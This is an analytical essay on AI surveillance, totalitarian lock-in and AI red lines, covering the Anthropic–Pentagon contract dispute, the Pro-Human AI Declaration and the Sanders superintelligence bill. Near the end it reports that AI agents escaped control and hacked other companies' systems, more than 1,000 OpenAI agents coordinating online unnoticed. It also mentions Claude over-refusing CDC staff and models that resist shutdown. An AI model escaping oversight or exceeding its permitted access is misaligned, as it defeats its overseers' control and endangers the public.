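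On Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan recalled giving a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century, which is closer to the 80,000 Hours estimate than it looks. But Caplan counted only a world government, while 80,000 Hours counts anyone who gains a decisive advantage over rivals. Its calculation seems to leave out a regime that entrenches itself in one large country without dominating others, although 80,000 Hours says this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

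All these numbers are guesses. Loi and colleagues objected that nobody can check probabilities of extinction against repeated trials. The same objection applies to these numbers and to Loi and colleagues' own suggestion that rights violations could lead to the collapse of society.

### Face recognition and protest in China

The evidence is better for one step of the argument, that AI helps a government suppress opposition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese police purchases of face recognition. They combined data on 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Among the contracts, they identified 28,023 between public security agencies and face-recognition firms.

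When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which influences whether people protest but is outside police control. They used an algorithm to identify which conditions, such as thunder or good visibility, predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then compared the effect of protest-friendly weather in prefectures where police had bought more AI with its effect where police had bought less.

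A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals. The main result was not very precise and narrowly missed statistical significance in two of the four versions.

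The study also gives some support to the claim that AI replaces people. Police forces hired fewer staff a year after buying AI, and a larger share of new hires had desk jobs. The contracts helped the industry too. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, and were three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance to control its own population may therefore make it easier for other governments to do the same.

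But reducing the effect of the weather on local protests is far from making a government impossible to remove. Beraja and colleagues say they do not believe AI is the main reason for China's political stability, at least not yet. However, their data end before language models could interpret conversations on a large scale, so the data may understate what a government could do now.

If cameras suppress protest only when software can recognise the people in the pictures, banning the software could protect protesters even where the cameras stay up. The European Parliament's 2023 proposal to ban live biometric identification took this approach.

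### Doubts about surveillance, permanence and treaties

Surveillance alone has not kept regimes in power. Caplan observed on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, and that repression eased in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death and in China after Mao's. East Germany had one of the densest informant networks in history, yet its government fell within weeks of the Berlin Wall opening.

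Supporters of the lock-in argument can reply that East Germany still depended on people. On the night the Wall opened, border officers let the crowds through instead of shooting. This is a good reply, but it implies that automating force matters more than surveillance, because a government that knows everything about its opponents can still fall if its soldiers won't defend it.

The claim that such a regime could be permanent is the weakest part of the argument. 80,000 Hours notes that no oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for more than about a century, but suggests that a dictator could give an AI system control of the army and police, make many copies of it, and use error correction to keep its goals constant. This assumes that the dictator can build an AI that reliably pursues his goals for centuries, and safety groups fear that nobody knows how to do that. If they are right, the dictator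 would be more likely to lose control of the AI than to rule through it. New technology could also help a resistance movement share information.

But lock-in doesn't have to be permanent to be a catastrophe. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and killed about a quarter of the population. A regime that AI kept in power for an extra thirty years could do enormous harm, and preventing that would be reason enough for a ban.

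The hardest objection for campaigners is that a treaty would not bind the governments most likely to abuse surveillance. Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. His main remedy for China is to stop selling it chips and chip-making equipment. He doubts that most international cooperation on AI will work. He sees some hope for a deal on biological weapons because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks," but that reasoning does not extend to surveillance, which many dictatorships do want.

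A ban could still help in democracies. A leader who wanted to seize power could break or repeal it, but if earlier governments had obeyed it, there would be no surveillance system ready to use. Building one takes time, during which courts, journalists and voters can react. The ban would have to cover intelligence agencies as well as police, but the EU AI Act exempts national security and so leaves out the agencies a would-be dictator would need most.

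### What Amodei would prohibit

Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines", and Anthropic's contract terms with the Pentagon became a test of the line on surveillance. He would support new civil-liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment to restrain the American government. He would use these lines as a precedent for an international taboo once democracies had drawn them. He suggests treating some large-scale AI surveillance as a crime against humanity.

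This argument treats one use ban as a precedent for another, not for frontier red lines. Amodei wants to address the risk of AI systems escaping control by starting with laws that make companies disclose their tests and safeguards, then adding stricter rules if stronger evidence emerges. He is more willing to legislate on biological weapons, and thinks the time for specific rules on them may be near. Anthropic might lose some government business under a surveillance ban, but a broad limit on frontier models would affect nearly everything it sells.

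The fear of lock-in can even be a reason to oppose frontier red lines. Amodei worries that AI will help design its successors and so give the leading country an advantage others can't overcome. He therefore wants democracies to stay ahead and to arm themselves with AI, within limits. Someone who accepts this reasoning would oppose a halt that bound only the United States and its allies, because China might take the lead. A halt that also bound China would avoid this problem, but Amodei is sceptical about cooperation, so he is unlikely to count on one.

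### Surveillance as protection against catastrophe

Other arguments about catastrophe support more surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would by default devastate the civilization that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, but Bostrom argues that it may eventually do so if research continues.

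Suppose somebody discovers how to destroy a city with materials that anyone can buy. If one person in a million would do it regardless of the punishment, the world has about 8,000 such people, and governments would have to catch them while they were still preparing.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that could do this. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects suspicious activity, it alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculated that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

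In the paper, he counts protection against a black ball as a reason in favour of such surveillance, and says some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return. But he does not say that governments should build such a system. He warns that having one on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

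*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection, estimating that halving the number of potential attackers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a disaster would take one attacker or thousands.

Caplan warned that turning to world government for protection against catastrophe could lead to totalitarianism, which could be worse than the catastrophe itself. According to 80,000 Hours, he would lower his 5% estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall over the next thousand years, and raise it to 25% if only one country remained. On these figures, the main danger is the loss of rival states, and surveillance by any single government matters less.

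A strict surveillance ban would make Bostrom's system illegal, and an emergency exception would not resolve the conflict. He argues that warning might come only hours or days before an attack, whereas the system would take years to build. A government would therefore have to build it in advance, which the ban should prevent.

Frontier red lines could reduce this conflict. Amodei fears that AI could give a disturbed loner the skills of a trained virologist. If developers stop their models from doing so, fewer people will be able to make a pathogen, and governments will have less reason to watch everyone. Anthropic uses a separate program to block answers that would help with biological weapons, which accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Governments could also require companies that make DNA to check their orders. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled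 an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

Rights groups thus have a stake in preventing catastrophes that AI makes possible. Bostrom expects that if attackers destroyed a few cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A surveillance ban would probably not last if the public felt that way.

### Monitoring chips or monitoring people

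Enforcing red lines on frontier AI also requires monitoring, but not necessarily of the public. A modern AI chip might complete about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip would need about 79 years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose, while a thousand chips would need about a month. Inspectors could therefore look for large groups of chips and ignore home computers.

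Other rules would take them closer to people's private lives.

| What inspectors monitor | What they can enforce | What they learn about people |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and locations of advanced chips | Limits on who can train large models | Mainly who the buyers are |
| Large training runs in data centres | Limits on computation | The developer's work, and customers' data if inspectors read the files |
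| Orders for DNA and laboratory equipment | Limits on making pathogens | The buyer's research |
| Users' conversations with a model | Bans on helping with weapons | Private questions, including medical and political ones |
| Everyone's movements and speech | Almost any law | Nearly everything |

The row on conversations shows where the two agendas could conflict in practice. A program that blocks a dangerous answer and keeps no record is much less intrusive than one that stores the conversation or reports the user to the police. A law could require blocking and restrict reporting, but investigators would then miss some people who were planning an attack.

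Data centres raise a similar problem because they also hold emails, medical records and company secrets. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must approve access and an inspector sees only the information needed for a particular decision. For example, an inspector might learn how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not what data the customer processed. He is unsure how well these safeguards would work in practice.

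80,000 Hours supports international monitoring of advanced AI, possibly with the power to shut systems down remotely, but warns that a totalitarian government could capture the institution. A dictator would have limited use for an institution that could only count chips, but would be far more tempted by one that could switch off any country's data centres, even if it never looked at anyone's personal data.

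The separation between monitoring chips and monitoring people may also weaken over time. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a hundredth of the computation, regulators would have to lower the limit to 10^22 operations, which a single chip could reach in under ten months. Inspectors would then have to consider university laboratories, small companies and perhaps private homes. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so if a developer published a dangerous model, enforcing a ban on its use could mean searching personal computers. Preventing its release would be much less intrusive, which gives privacy campaigners a reason to want red lines for frontier models that apply before publication.

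## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance

Anthropic's military contracts already included a limit on domestic surveillance when Dario Amodei called for legal limits on it in January 2026. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted the contract limit removed. Anthropic's refusal started a dispute over a use ban that the frontier developer had written itself. The same week, news came out that the company had loosened a limit on its own frontier models.

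### The contract and its two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

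That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

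Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that if this was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more limited. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but considered current models too unreliable to control them and offered to help improve the models. The surveillance exception was therefore closer to a lasting ban than the weapons exception, which could lapse as the technology improved.

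On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower, applying only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic nonetheless told the court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of the original agreement.

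### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide which lawful uses to allow, because they answer to voters and courts for how they use the armed forces and Anthropic's executives do not. If a supplier can forbid a lawful kind of surveillance, another supplier could forbid a lawful operation that most of the public supports. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the armed forces face operational uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

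Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but a commander could still reasonably worry that the company might object next time.

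Rights groups rely on a similar principle when they ask legislatures, rather than companies, to ban surveillance. But they disagree with the Pentagon about what should happen while no law addresses the issue.

The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers. Amodei accepted its right to do so and offered to help move its work to another company. The argument is a much weaker reason to stop defence contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

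### Two courts and two definitions of risk

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But the company could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it, and government lawyers later said that such access was not their real concern. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public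 criticism, and that it should have given the company a hearing before punishing it.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to order agencies to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic's passing citations of procurement laws did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The loss had little practical effect because she had already found that his order was unlawful retaliation.

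The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the second designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. The table shows where the two courts differed.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
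| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The majority did not think it mattered that Anthropic had no "kill switch", because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also held that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", and that any replacement for Anthropic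 would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the second designation remains in force. Lin's ruling also remained in effect after the September decision (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

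Neither court approved the surveillance limit. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue for it in public, but she said the Pentagon could choose any supplier, including one with no such limit.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect frontier safeguards too, because a developer that trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons is also deciding what the model will do for the government. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, probably because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied, but the Pentagon's lawyers had repeatedly cited the incident in their briefs. They thus used a safeguard of the kind safety groups want as evidence against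 a company defending a ban of the kind rights groups want. The Pentagon would probably welcome most limits on biological weapons, but under the majority's reading it could decide which of a supplier's safeguards to tolerate.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*, an Associated Press article, that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was attacking a rival that had just taken his customer, but the two companies' terms do differ.

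Suppose an agency buys the phone-location records of a million Americans and asks a model to list everyone who attended two protests. If the purchase and the search are both legal, a contract that allows all lawful uses permits the search. Anthropic's exception would prohibit it, because the exception covers mass surveillance of Americans even when it is legal. If, as Amodei argues, the main problem is that the law permits too much, a limit that follows existing law adds little protection.

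But Anthropic's limit was also hard to enforce. Lin found that it was purely contractual. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Like most use bans, the limit depended on someone discovering a breach afterwards. On a classified network, that person would probably have to be an official or a contractor. The stricter wording would at least give such a person a breach to report.

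### Who supported Anthropic

On 22 April alone, outsiders filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Only one outsider, Thayer, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a joint amicus brief. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed another with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other organisations. The same five groups filed in California in June (Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al., *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026, cover). Technology-policy organisations and writers, including the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, filed a separate brief.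 Former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed others.

None of the best-known safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit. The closest thing to a safety argument came in the California case, where 38 AI company employees warned that the government's actions would discourage debate among the people best placed to understand the technology's potential for "catastrophic misuse".

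Rights groups and safety groups therefore did not campaign jointly. Rights groups did real legal work to help a frontier developer, but they did it to defend free speech and a limit on surveillance, both of which they already cared about. Safety groups may have helped in less visible ways, or may have thought they had little to add to a case about procurement law. But a brief from a safety group would have been better evidence of a coalition than the shared signatures on the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

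Some of Anthropic's supporters had no interest in either kind of ban. The technology lobby CCIA, which had criticised both the bans and the model rules in the EU AI Act on its website, signed a brief with three other trade associations. The associations' members sell to the government and could face the same punishment. The wide support shows that many organisations opposed the punishment, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would support a law against mass surveillance.

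Hegseth connected the two agendas to attack Anthropic. In his announcement, he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", the movement that has funded much of the safety field. The limits he objected to concerned surveillance and weapons, not extinction. Anthropic's association with the safety movement thus gave him an easy way to dismiss a use ban without discussing surveillance.

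### A limit that protects only Americans

An obvious human-rights objection to Anthropic's line is that a ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not protect the other 95% or so of the world's population. Amodei's statement explicitly supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and neither of the two exceptions would stop the Pentagon from using Claude to monitor the population of a foreign city. Yet his main argument, about what AI can piece together from scattered records, applies equally to people in Nairobi or Tehran.

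Limiting the ban to domestic surveillance makes more sense if the main fear is lock-in. An American president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need to watch Americans, so a domestic ban addresses that danger directly. It is also easier to defend in Washington, where a company that refused to help spy on foreign adversaries would have had far fewer allies. But if privacy is everyone's right, nationality is no reason to withhold it. The European Parliament's 2023 proposal to ban live biometric identification in public would have protected tourists and citizens equally.

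Rights groups and people worried about lock-in could therefore both support Anthropic against the Pentagon but disagree about what a surveillance law should say. American rights groups could accept a domestic ban as a first step. Groups elsewhere would not benefit directly, and might fear that the ban would make surveillance of foreigners look acceptable.

### The pause commitment

Anthropic had also promised to limit its own development of frontier AI. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. It committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to make them safe by those standards. This conditional limit was less strict than a frontier red line, but it could have stopped the company's main work.

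Anthropic dropped that promise in 2026, saying it made no sense to pause if rivals kept racing ahead, according to the campaign site *Do not accept*. *Time* magazine reported the change on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Within three days, the public learned that Anthropic had loosened a limit on frontier AI and that it would not give up a ban on how its AI could be used.

There is no sign that the company traded one for the other. The Pentagon's demands concerned how it could use Claude, not when Anthropic should stop training new models, and Lin's account of months of negotiation does not mention the pause commitment. The company attributed the change to competition from other developers. A July 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, also cited in *Do not accept*, gives that explanation some support. It found that four AI companies had weakened or dropped promises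 to pause, and Pentagon pressure on Anthropic would not explain why the other three did so.

Yet the reason Anthropic gave for dropping the pause would also have justified dropping the surveillance limit. OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon within hours, so the refusal did not keep advanced AI from the department. Amodei defended the refusal on different grounds, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On that view, a company should not take part in a wrong even if another company will. A safety campaigner could make the same argument against training a model that the company cannot make safe.

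One difference between the two limits is what Anthropic could lose by keeping them. When Amodei refused, the known risks were losing a contract worth up to $200 million and being excluded from defence work. In a long pause, Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers, and with it much of its influence over how others build AI. That gives the company a reason to treat the two limits differently, but also a commercial motive. If Anthropic treated them differently because it feared losing ground to rivals, a law requiring every leading developer to pause under the same conditions would remove that fear, but a law against mass surveillance would not.

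## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the US bill to ban superintelligence

On 4 March 2026, the day the Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a set of 33 principles on AI. The declaration calls for a prohibition on superintelligence and for protection of children, family life and personal data. It combines parts of both agendas, as the Global Call did in September 2025, but it addresses American voters instead of diplomats.

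According to the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the text at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Nguyen, in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes a secret conference of about 90 political and community leaders there in January. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so they need not accept every one. Project Liberty Institute signed while noting that some liability provisions needed more work.

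### Demands on companies, but not on police

The declaration includes several frontier red lines. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Powerful systems would need an off-switch that works promptly, and developers could not design systems that copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.

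Other principles protect the people who use AI. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. AI would not be allowed to addict users through manipulation or flattery, or to exploit data about their mental or emotional states. People could have their personal data deleted from training sets, along with anything a system had inferred from it.

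The Pro-Human AI Declaration does not use the word "surveillance". Its closest principle is that AI must not curtail liberty, free speech, religious practice or association. A campaigner could argue that this rules out identifying everyone at a protest, but a police force could answer that it had not stopped anybody from attending. The principle on emotional data does not help much either, because it protects "users", and someone filmed in the street is not a user. The right to delete inferences would help people whose location records an agency had bought, but only if they knew about the purchase.

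One likely reason for the omission is that the declaration blames a corporate "race to replace" people and most of its principles restrict AI companies, whereas governments are usually the buyers of mass surveillance. The coalition also ratified the text before Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon became major news.

### Who signed, and which civil-liberties groups did not

The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Individual signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the consumer advocate Ralph Nader; and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck.

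More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its launch, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. The list has since grown past 200, but it now includes many small businesses and a few duplicates, so its length is a poor measure of political strength.

Several groups concerned with democracy and civil liberties joined, including Common Cause, Public Citizen, Protect Democracy, the Demand Progress Education Fund and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Access Now and Amnesty International are not on the list. Perhaps nobody invited them, or perhaps they thought the text included too little about surveillance. They were still interested in the subject, since three of the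 six filed briefs for Anthropic the following month.

Two individual signatures are better evidence that the camps are moving closer. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and is president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, signed a text that would prohibit superintelligence. So did Mike Kubzansky, who heads the Omidyar Network, one of the rights funders in Humanity AI.

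However, Bannon, Beck and Rice had already signed the institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence, which made no demands about children or personal data. So the declaration's broader text was not needed to win them over. It may have mattered more to the unions and churches, whose members have more immediate worries about jobs and families.

### The poll of 1,004 likely voters

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll to accompany the declaration and published the results in *New Poll* (2026). On 19 and 20 February, 1,004 likely voters chose online between pairs of opposing statements. The table shortens the wording reported by the institute.

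| Subject | Statement favouring limits | Opposing statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall direction | AI serves people, humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, and companies answer for harm | AI moves fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works | 80% to 10% |
| Human control | People decide what to delegate and can stop AI systems | AI gets more independence for the sake of speed and scale | 77% to 11% |
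| Concentration of power | Prevent monopolies and share the benefits broadly | Concentration is natural, and policy should not punish size | 69% to 16% |
| Relationships | AI should not replace family, friends or faith, and children need extra protection | AI may act as tutor, coach or companion if users want | 73% to 15% |
| Companies | Builders are responsible for harm, under clear safety standards | Accountability should focus on real negligence and fraud | 72% to 15% |

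The wording is a bigger problem than the margin of error, which was 4.7 points, far too small to explain these gaps. The first statement in the top row offers several attractive things at once, so someone who cared only about children's safety would probably have joined the 80% who chose it, whatever they thought of superintelligence. The opposing statement mentions none of the benefits its supporters would claim, such as medical breakthroughs or a lead over China. Earlier experiments on headlines and campaign messages also showed that answers can vary with framing.

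Respondents also rated individual principles. 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety, 9% disagreed, and 22% took neither side. Support for an off-switch was higher, at 83%.

The poll provides much less information about the rights agenda. Respondents rated principles in all five of the declaration's groups, but the published account gives no figures for the individual principles on liberty, data rights or psychological privacy. None of the published questions required a choice between the two agendas, so the poll cannot show which one respondents would give up first.

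### What the bill would prohibit

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines this as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had described a lower threshold, which a system could meet by matching people across "a broad range" of tasks.

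A second prohibition covers systems that are not superintelligent but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and any one of them is enough for a system to be banned, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

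The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. In the EU, the same threshold only brings extra duties. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

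The sponsors' summary contains no ban on surveillance or manipulation. The closest provision concerns a precursor trait, the ability to deceive humans. The EU's ban on manipulative AI depends on likely harm, whereas the American bill would prohibit the ability itself. Read literally, the bill would ban many ordinary systems, such as a chatbot that bluffs about its budget while haggling over a used car.

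### The case for the bill and the case against it

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, bases the case for a ban on events of the previous summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one incident, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet and coordinated with one another, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, and similar promises from OpenAI and Meta, as commitments the law would enforce.

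Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

Reason objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. Any frontier red line does that by design, so the objection will not persuade anyone who already supports such limits. Reason's criticism of the drafting is stronger. The sponsors said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, which is one of the traits the bill forbids. By that description, the bill would outlaw existing products immediately, though Roll Call reports that Casar said it would not pause all AI systems.

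The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, and the ban covers possessing or funding a forbidden system as well as deploying one. If a laboratory trains a coding assistant and its testers then discover that it can run AI experiments unaided, the laboratory already possesses a prohibited system. It might escape punishment if it could not have foreseen the result, but it would have a reason to test less closely next time. Under the bill, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expected some laboratories to find and correct them. A clear exemption for developers who report what they find would make that easier.

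Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, had doubts about the bill even though he and the Alliance had both signed the declaration. He praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Where the rights demands went

The table compares the declaration with the bill as its sponsors and the press describe it.

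| Subject | Declaration, March | Bill, September |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Prohibited until there is scientific consensus and public support | Permanently banned |
| Self-improvement | No systems designed to improve themselves autonomously | No systems able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research |
| Weapons of mass destruction | AI must not control them | No systems able to help design them |
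| Shutdown | A working off-switch | Department supervises removal of the ability to subvert shutdown |
| Manipulation | No addiction through manipulation, no exploiting of emotional data | No ban on the practice, but the ability to deceive is a precursor trait |
| Children | No exploitation through emotional attachment | No provision |
| Personal data | Rights to access, correct and delete it | No provision |
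| Surveillance | Not named | No provision |

The bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently, while the declaration calls for a conditional prohibition, so the 69% who supported a conditional prohibition did not necessarily support the bill's version. The bill also omits almost all of the declaration's protections for users. These do not seem to have been dropped in negotiations, because they were also missing from the summary that Sanders and Casar released three weeks before introducing the bill.

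The bill may not be based on the declaration. The September announcement does not mention it, and Sanders had been working on AI limits for months. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 25 March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. That law would have to protect privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the accompanying announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the 2023 pause letter. Another possible influence is ControlAI, a safety group that signed the declaration. It has said it is working with legislators in several countries on superintelligence bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

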